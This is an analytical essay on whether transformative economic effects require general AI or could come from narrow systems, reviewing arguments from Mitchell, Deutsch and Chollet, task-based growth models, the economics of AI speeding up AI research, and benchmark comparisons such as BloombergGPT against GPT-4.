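Deep Blue is a good example of the fallacy, since its success at chess was almost no evidence about whether machines could hold a conversation. But a bad inference can still have a true conclusion. A monkey climbing a tree makes no useful progress toward the moon, whereas an engineer building a series of larger rockets might. We therefore need evidence about whether a particular method can lead to general competence. Language models provide some, because successive models could do more kinds of task, and the range of tasks is what is in dispute. In 2021 Mitchell gave carrying on a conversation as an example of things that are effortless for people but hardest for machines. Conversation is now among the most common uses of AI, while her other example,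 walking down a crowded pavement, remains difficult for robots.

If, as she argues, progress on narrow tasks is weak evidence about AGI, a forecaster should not shorten an AGI forecast every time a specialised system breaks a record. Specialised systems could still have large effects, but shortcut learning could limit them. For example, a medical system that relies on a quirk of one hospital's scans will fail at hospitals whose scans lack it.

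### Creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Mitchell and thinks that AI and AGI are opposites. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. He argues that updating probabilities on evidence can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. A person can also decide what to explain, and can change that aim halfway through.

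David Deutsch argues that adding more predetermined functions to an AI will not produce generality. Every advance in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has confined the program more tightly to lines of play likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI, by contrast, could play for an amusing position or refuse to play. Deutsch says it therefore has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed test determines which output is right for a given input. He concludes that to build an AGI, developers will have to stop defining an objective and training a program to meet it.

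Even if Deutsch is right that nobody can write down an objective for creating explanations, his conclusion needs the further premise that training for one objective cannot produce an ability that the objective doesn't specify. His account of human evolution makes this premise doubtful. He argues that the benefits of preserving cultural knowledge drove the evolution of our ancestors' brains, and that the ability to create new explanations came with it. He rules out the benefits of innovation as the cause because hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. Gwern similarly claims that text prediction is a simple objective that may require complex abilities. Deutsch can say that language models have not acquired the ability to create explanations, but that is a claim about the models and needs evidence.

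According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that a test Sam Altman proposed would be convincing evidence of AGI. In the test, a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the answer. A solution alone would presumably not convince Deutsch, since he considers choosing the problem part of thinking. Employers may care much less about that part because most firms already know which problems they want solved. A system could therefore do a great deal of paid work without being an AGI in Deutsch's sense.

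### Skill that somebody has bought

François Chollet, who designed the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by programmers, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a given task. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he therefore defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency", measured over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights in his formula, each task contributes roughly

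skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience),

where priors are what the system starts with and experience is what it takes in while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task and one used a hundred times as much knowledge and practice, it gets a hundredth of the credit.

Under this definition, a high score is weak evidence of how a system will handle the next task unless we also know how much training produced it. Because it is only a definition, it cannot show that scaling will fail to produce useful skills. The amount of training needed matters most for work where examples are scarce, such as repairing a machine of which only three exist. For translating contracts, where examples are plentiful, skill gained through extensive training may be adequate. A language model that learns a new task from five examples looks very efficient until we count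 the trillions of words it read beforehand. Chollet's formula counts those words, but a customer who pays only for the five examples may reasonably ignore them.

The self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) likewise argues that scaling increases a model's coverage but not its ability to adapt. Its example is that a large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This example is weak because the model can write a program that builds a decision tree. Kriuk argues more convincingly that people still choose the data, prompts and training settings, so human work has shifted rather than disappeared.

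### A proof that learning from data is intractable

The objections so far leave open whether enough data and computation would eventually produce general competence. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to settle this question in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle do it, but they argue that no practical process of learning from data could find the right program.

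They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of people's behaviour in different situations as she has time for, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to produce a program of limited size whose behaviour matches the human examples somewhat better than chance. She must do this in a practical amount of time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof works by reduction. Any method that could always do her job could also tell whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or none does noticeably better than guessing. A practical solution to that second problem would give practical (randomised) solutions to the whole class of problems called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such solutions exist.

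In a reply published the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The proof covers a learner that must cope with any pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible, but human behaviour is a much more specific target. To repair the proof, Guerzhoy writes, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data contain the hard cases, and also account for the biases of actual learning systems, which favour some patterns over others.

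Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The reduction doesn't depend on the examples coming from people, so the same reasoning would imply that learning from examples of chess moves or handwritten digits is intractable, yet machines do this routinely. Planning delivery routes is also intractable in the worst case, but delivery firms still do it. Learning human-like cognition may still be hard, but how much computation it takes is an open question that depends on the structure of human behaviour.

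### No free lunch

The same gap between all possible problems and the ones we actually meet runs through the mathematical case for specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of that case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose that an algorithm is searching for good values of an unknown function f by checking m different points, one after another. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

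Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function f from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, and d is any sequence of values that the search might find. If every function counts equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, including random guessing. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning algorithms, which concerns their errors on examples outside the training data.

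For example, three boxes may each hold a prize or be empty, which allows eight arrangements. Ann and Bob may each open two boxes, and both start with box 1. If Ann finds a prize there, she opens box 2 next. Otherwise, she opens box 3. Bob does the reverse. Over all eight arrangements, each of them finds no prize in two cases, one prize in four and two prizes in two, for an average of one.

Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match. Only four arrangements remain:

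| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Ann finds | Bob finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | Empty | Prize | 1 | 0 |
| Prize | Prize | Empty | 2 | 1 |
| Prize | Prize | Prize | 2 | 2 |

Ann now averages 1.25 prizes and Bob 0.75, and she never does worse than he does. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to them. Real tasks are like this second case. Almost all the functions in the theorem's sum are patternless, whereas medicine, law and engineering share language, logic and a physical world. One learner could therefore beat another on every task people care about. The theorem also does not imply that specialists have an advantage, because a specialist's average over all possible problems is no better than anyone else's.

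Goldfeder and colleagues also make the argument in terms of resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. This assumes that what a system learns for one task is useless for the others. Suppose 100 specialists each have a training budget of 1 unit, and a general model gets all 100 units. If half of its training is useful for every task and the rest is divided equally among them, each task benefits from 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 units, compared with 1 for a specialist. If none of the training is useful for more than one task, each task gets 1 unit either way. The comparison depends on developers being able to pool their budgets, which is how they pay for general-purpose models.

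### Negative transfer

This arithmetic leaves out the possibility that tasks interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on research into "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Two separate models can reach zero error by setting w to 1 for task A and −1 for task B. A shared model has its lowest total error at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task.

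If the shared model can tell which task it faces and has a second number to adjust, it can keep a separate setting for each task, which removes the conflict. Some large models do something similar by routing each input to a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues take this routing as a sign that breadth comes from repeated specialisation. They therefore expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry to predict protein folding less well than a specialist, unless it recovers specialisation internally.

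That exception is a large concession, because a model that specialises internally is still one model to the firm that trains it and the customer who uses it, and it can share whatever its tasks have in common. Negative transfer is therefore a reason to specialise somewhere, but not necessarily to build separate products. A later section covers experiments on how often tasks help or harm each other in practice. Sutton is also pessimistic about transfer. He told Patel that training a network on something new often wipes out what it knew before, and that researchers have few automatic ways to promote good transfer.

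### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. This is their answer to why, if specialisation wins, the most successful animal seems to be a generalist. They distinguish two things people mean by calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and understanding a scene. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the same adult cannot play grandmaster chess or compose like Beethoven. The other is that humans can train for almost any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that no amount of training gives a person a bat's echolocation.

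In a public post in December 2025, Hassabis charged that this confuses general with universal intelligence. His argument rests on the idea of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Elon Musk sided with him. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and hold that in practice a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

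Each side uses a standard for generality that barely distinguishes between systems. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Being able to run a program is also different from being able to discover it by learning. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so by the other side's standard nothing could be general and the word would have no use. Deutsch makes a claim close to Hassabis's, that human brains can think anything an AGI could, limited only by speed and memory. But what a mind could do with unlimited time is a poor guide to what it will do at work. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch with survey results in which more than a fifth of American adults could not perform tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip.

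The dispute matters less for economic forecasts than its intensity suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis's own definition of AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Such a system would have the same economic effects whether or not we call the human range general. The useful part of their argument is that a target defined by human abilities leaves out valuable tasks that people do badly, such as finding patterns in data with thousands of dimensions.

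### Adaptability before breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialisation but accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They distinguish knowledge of a domain from concentration on it. As computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This is consistent with Sutton's examples, in which general methods produced specialised game-playing systems.

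Their proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, puts speed of learning ahead of breadth. They say it is closest to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and see no reason to measure it against human performance. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, together with "world models" that let it simulate the results of an action before taking it. Such a system would acquire generic knowledge first and specialise afterwards. Language models also use self-supervised learning, by predicting text, so the disagreement with advocates of scaling is partly about what a system should predict.

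Goldfeder and colleagues think that predicting one token at a time is brittle because errors accumulate. In the simplest version, a model with probability e of an error at each step completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Patel described models that detect partway through a mathematics problem that their approach is wrong and start again. If a model corrects most of its mistakes, long tasks become feasible even at error rates where the formula gives almost no chance of success, so the argument depends on how reliably models correct themselves.

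Such an adaptable system would resemble Drexler's service for making new services. Most of what it produced could be narrow, but the system itself would count as AGI under any definition based on learning if it could quickly learn to exceed people at every human task. The case for specialisation is therefore a much stronger reason to expect narrow products than to expect that developers can make them without a general learner.

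## What economic models say about automating some tasks but not all

Even if developers need a general learner to make narrow products, those products might be enough to transform the economy. The think tank RethinkX states this view most plainly in *Myth* (2026). Employers need particular tasks done, and a robot that folds laundry or welds seams has to be good only at that task. A collection of narrow systems, with robot bodies for the physical work, could therefore disrupt labour without AGI. On this view, AGI would speed up the disruption but not trigger it. Where a robot's software is not yet good enough, a person can operate the robot remotely while the software learns from the recordings.

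RethinkX also expects that by the 2040s there will be virtually nothing people can do that machines can't do better and more cheaply. Together, those machines would have the scope of AGI under most definitions, though no single machine would. The argument moves from machines doing many tasks to machines doing nearly all of them, and the two could have very different effects. RethinkX's examples, such as AlphaFold and chess engines, show that a narrow system can be superhuman at one task, but not how much an economy gains when machines do some tasks and people do the rest.

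### Free machines and the tasks that remain

Economists study this with task-based models, in which an economy makes its output from many tasks and either people or machines do each one. In the usual version, with equally important tasks, total output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues used for teams, 1 divided by the average of 1/yᵢ.

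Suppose an economy has 100 tasks with one worker on each, and units are chosen so that output starts at 1. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. At σ = 0.5, the automated tasks each contribute 0 to the average of 1/yᵢ. If the displaced workers do nothing, the other tasks still contribute 1 each, so the average is 0.5 and output is 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets two workers, the average falls to 0.25, and output rises to 4.

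The same calculation for other values gives these multiples of the original output:

| Elasticity | Displaced workers | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Stay put | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | Move | 2.5 | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | Stay put | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Move | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | Stay put | 8 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.75 | Move | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
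| 1 | Either | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, an unlimited supply of any single task makes total output unlimited, so unlimited typing could make up for a shortage of nurses. Below 1 it can't, and the work that people still do limits total output, though that limit can be very high. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) estimates that output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. To match that growth with workers free to move between tasks, machines would have to take over about 78% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 89% at 0.25. In principle, then, narrow systems could bring about a transformation on the scale of the industrial one and still leave a good deal of work to people.

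The gains are also very uneven. At 0.5, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by only 2%, whereas going from 98% to 99% quadruples it, because workers can then concentrate on half as many tasks. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu emphasize this. If full automation is possible, they find it hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth, since automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. A forecaster who accepts the arithmetic therefore has to ask whether narrow systems can automate the last few percent of tasks, which are likely to include work that nobody foresaw when building those systems.

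Economists know little about the elasticity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, the value Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed in 2022. That figure comes from a 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti infer limits on the elasticity from how easily capital replaces labour in general, and assume a value below 0.5.

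All of this evidence comes from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, but the example works only if the elasticity stays the same as some tasks become free, and it may well change. Firms redesign products around whatever is cheap, as when a video call replaces a business trip, and more of this redesign would raise the elasticity over time. On the other hand, the remaining tasks might be the ones that nothing can replace.

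### How much of the economy AI reaches

Forecasts for the next few years depend more on how many tasks AI will affect than on the elasticity. Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is the best-known low one. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that Acemoglu forecasts a 0.71% gain in US productivity over ten years and limits AI's exposure to 5% of output. These figures imply an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected work (0.71% ÷ 5%).

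The multiplication applies Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the improvement times that activity's share of spending. The elasticity does not appear in the calculation because the theorem is an approximation for small changes. If AI affected half of the economy with the same average saving, the gain would be 7%, so the forecast is low mostly because the exposure is low.

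Acemoglu defends the low exposure estimate by dividing tasks into easy and hard. An easy task, such as transcribing audio, has an objective measure of success and a simple relation between action and outcome. A hard task, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, depends heavily on context, and it may never become clear whether the result was right. He expects AI to learn hard tasks mainly by imitating people, and therefore to perform them no better than an average person.

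Korinek replies that difficulty is a spectrum and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. Shenk cites AI passing medical and legal licensing exams in support of Korinek, and its trouble with laundry in support of Acemoglu. The exam results are weaker evidence than they seem, because exam questions have known correct answers and so count as easy in Acemoglu's sense.

Shenk describes the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% annual growth in Korinek's scenarios as 25-fold. The disagreement is far larger, because Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, and ten years of 18% growth would multiply output by 5.2.

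Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. They extend Acemoglu's sum by splitting AI's reach into parts that a reader can dispute separately. To first order, the gain in total factor productivity (the output that extra labour and capital don't account for) is

labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those performed with AI × saving on each.

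In their middle scenario for the start of 2030, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, mainly because automation draws in additional machines. They compare three scenarios with an economy without AI:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

They describe the modest effect as only slightly higher than Acemoglu's estimate, and they assign no probabilities to the three scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

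The extreme scenario matters most for the case for narrow AI. In it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while people still do the rest and robots make no rapid advances. Growth still reaches 15% a year, more than seven times the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI. However, this growth comes mostly from AI spreading to more tasks, so it would slow down once the spreading stopped. Korinek and colleagues also choose the share of work AI performs as an input. This kind of model does not distinguish between one general system and a thousand narrow ones, so it cannot be used to determine whether narrow systems could perform that much of the work.

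### Whether the hardest tasks run out

The example with free machines leaves out the time and money needed to build them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes a limited stock of machines alongside the supply of labour. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines can do half of all tasks, output doubles when there are as many units of machinery as of labour. With ten times as many, it rises 3.6-fold, and only an unlimited stock gives the full factor of 4. When the amounts of machinery and labour are equal, making the other half of the tasks automatable adds nothing until somebody builds more machines.

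In their model, people can become economically replaceable well before machines can do everything. With K units of machinery and L units of labour, wages fall to what a unit of machinery earns once machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks. In one illustration, with ten units of machinery per unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85%, while output keeps growing. This supports RethinkX's argument about the disruption of labour, but it gives no reason to expect that narrow systems will be able to do 80% of tasks.

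Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the complexity of the most demanding task machines can do grows exponentially at a steady rate. The outcome depends on whether task complexity has an upper limit. If it has none, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never take over all of them. In the example with free machines, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year gives growth of about 2%, so automation can continue forever while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. Korinek and Suh likewise find that output and wages in this scenario rise at roughly the pace of the past century.

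If the complexity of tasks has a limit, machines reach it after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in another. Growth is then about ten times as fast, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a third scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first and recover only after enough investment has made labour scarce again.

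The argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power, so no human task can need more than a finite amount. That seems right, but a task that is computationally feasible may still lack training data, and society may reserve some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people. A single ranking of tasks by the computation they need also suits general-purpose models better than narrow ones. It implies that cheaper computation brings every task up to a given level within reach at once, but somebody has to build each narrow system, and many small tasks might not repay the cost.

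Korinek and Suh offer one argument that helps the case for narrow AI, which is that new jobs only recombine small, unchanging tasks. Writing prompts for a language model, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before such models existed. If they are right, a large enough collection of narrow systems would already cover jobs that nobody has invented yet. However, their list of the tasks in teaching includes keeping track of the plan while doing everything else, and a system that could do this for any job would be general in an important respect.

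Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure how much of past US growth came from automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, puts the share at around half. On their account, automation raises growth mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. At the level of tasks, they find that capital productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. The earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison, and Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

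Over 30 years, a gap of 3 points multiplies machines' productivity relative to people's by about 2.4, and a gap of 5 points multiplies it by about 4.3. Their method also needs an assumption about which tasks machines take over next. In slides from January 2026, they assume these are, on average, the tasks with the highest labour costs.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are low because some tasks, which they call "weak links", hold back the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, which applies the pace of Moore's law (the long-run doubling of chip performance) everywhere, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a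 blog post about a talk by Jones. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Weak links alone therefore do not rule out fast growth, and much of the disagreement is about how soon those tasks will be automated.

In a companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects a delay because growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of tasks are automated. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as predicting that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, even though its effect on growth stays modest in the medium term.

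In a 2025 paper on work after AGI, Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but leaves some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, so his result describes what follows AGI and is not evidence that narrow systems could have the same effects.

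Bottlenecks also create strong incentives to remove them. In the example at an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks makes output 100 times larger, and all spending now goes to the 10 tasks that people still do, since the others are free. Spending on each of those tasks has risen a thousandfold, from 1% of the original economy to 10% of one 100 times the size. That would pay for a great deal of research into automating it, so a task is unlikely to remain a bottleneck merely because a specialised system is too expensive. But a large reward doesn't help if nobody knows how to build the system, which is when a general learner would be most valuable.

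Checking AI's work may be a lasting bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that growth will be limited by the time people have to verify what AI does, and that the debate over what counts as AGI is becoming a distraction. They point out that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds.

If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, and a person must check every piece, people can approve at most ten times as much work as before, however capable the machines are. This limit would not hold everywhere, because software tests and formal proofs already check some results without a person. But Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. Separately built narrow systems might share fewer blind spots than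 copies of one general model, a possible advantage of specialisation that growth models omit.

### Whether automating AI research would be enough

The discussion so far treats all tasks as equally important, but research and development might matter more than any other kind of work. In 2021 Karnofsky described PASTA, a hypothetical system or collection of systems whose name stands for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". If PASTA could do research and development, it could invent machines to do everything else, including teaching children and folding laundry, so those skills alone would be enough for transformative AI.

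Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this in 2025. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating work broadly across the economy, because research explains less of past growth than people assume. They also doubt that research is a narrow skill, since a researcher's job draws on many abilities besides abstract reasoning. AI that could do the whole job would probably have automated much other work already. If they are right, PASTA is a poor example of narrow AI succeeding, because it would require most of the breadth of AGI.

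Growth models support both sides. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several in which bottlenecks within research limit the gain. The exception is a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios illustrate the more sceptical result. Korinek and colleagues assume that research takes the same share of GDP with AI as without it, and that new ideas get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, AI raises research input by about 32% (0.28 log points). This eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by only 0.6% by 2030. They omit some of the feedback from research to further automation, so they call their figure a likely lower bound. Korinek is also one of Davidson's co-authors, which suggests that the two results differ because of what each model includes.

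### Narrow and broad acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the most specific case, in which AI speeds up AI research. It models algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Efficiency has improved about 700-fold for the standard GPT-2 set in 2019. Better algorithms make more capable models, which can help find still better algorithms, but progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

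They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. This requires that

r × e × c > 1,

where r is the return to research, e is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and c is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

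One round of improvement illustrates the condition. They estimate c at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. They estimate r at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. With r at 1, once algorithms are three times as efficient, keeping them improving at the same pace takes three times the research effort. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points must therefore triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

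Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has been adding about 9% to productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point (ln(4)/16 = 0.087). At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by about 1.9, but the threshold is 3. To reach it, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

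The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff estimated it themselves. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Speeding up people's tasks speeds up research by less, since research also needs computing power for experiments. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% per point.

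But 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one estimate they cite, which covers every stage of building a model, is tenfold. At that rate, if research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. But inputs may have grown faster since companies began using AI heavily in their own research, which would raise the threshold. The calculation therefore gives little assurance that the feedback is too weak, though it does identify the quantities that AI companies would need to publish.

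A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread beyond it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The acceleration requires only the narrow ones to feed back into research. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has an extra term, which measures how the effect of better algorithms on them changes as algorithms improve. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds 10 points of research skill, but adds 10 points of broad skill the first time, 5 the next, then 2.5, and so on. Research skill can rise without limit, but broad skill never gains more than 20 points, however quickly the doublings come.

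This could happen if improving algorithms needs only computation and automatic scoring, while other work needs data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect faster progress on tasks that are easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields. Their calibration can't test this prediction because it uses a single score for both kinds of capability.

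Weak links can also appear within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some parts of the work can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

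Breadth would also strengthen the feedback. More useful AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. An AI system good only at AI research would benefit little from this loop, except through investors' expectations. But narrow research ability might produce breadth indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such algorithms would supply the on-the-job learning that Patel finds missing, so the narrow system would transform the economy by inventing a general one.

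The companies' own figures show AI doing more of the research, but they don't measure how much faster progress has become. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI makes it easy to write more.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude's judgement with that of human researchers is more relevant to the weak links. In decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable, although Cunningham and colleagues had no figures for the initial share.

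## Tests of specialised against general-purpose models on the same task

Researchers can test whether a specialised model does a particular job better than a general one by giving both the same task, but it is hard to keep everything else equal. Ideally, the two models would have the same size, age and amount of training, and would differ only in how much of that training concerned the task. In most published tests the general model is also larger and newer, so when it does better, its broader training may not be the reason.

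"Specialised" also covers both general models with extra training on, say, medical text and systems like AlphaFold that can do only one task. The first kind has a much weaker record against general models than the second.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described its own language model for finance in *BloombergGPT*. The model has 50.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 569 billion tokens. Its developers wanted to test whether training on good financial data would improve results on financial tasks. The model mostly did better on these tasks than the open general models of the time.

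OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tried it on the five public tasks that Bloomberg had used, and compared both models with small models that other researchers had trained for each task:

| Task | Test items | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
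| Sentiment of financial news | 970 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs | 223 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 2,114 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 98 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about accounts | 421 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses items or reports false ones.

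GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues followed Bloomberg's set-up but took BloombergGPT's scores from the published paper. Differences in the prompts might therefore explain a small gap like the one on headlines, but they are unlikely to explain one as large as 76 to 43. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from that of breadth.

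The small models beat BloombergGPT on every task and GPT-4 on two. They also won on a sixth task, identifying how two entities named in a company filing are related, by 56 to 47. But their performance could depend heavily on their training data. The program that found names, which used a statistical method older than today's language models called a conditional random field, scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17 after training on general text. GPT-4 scored 36 without seeing any examples.

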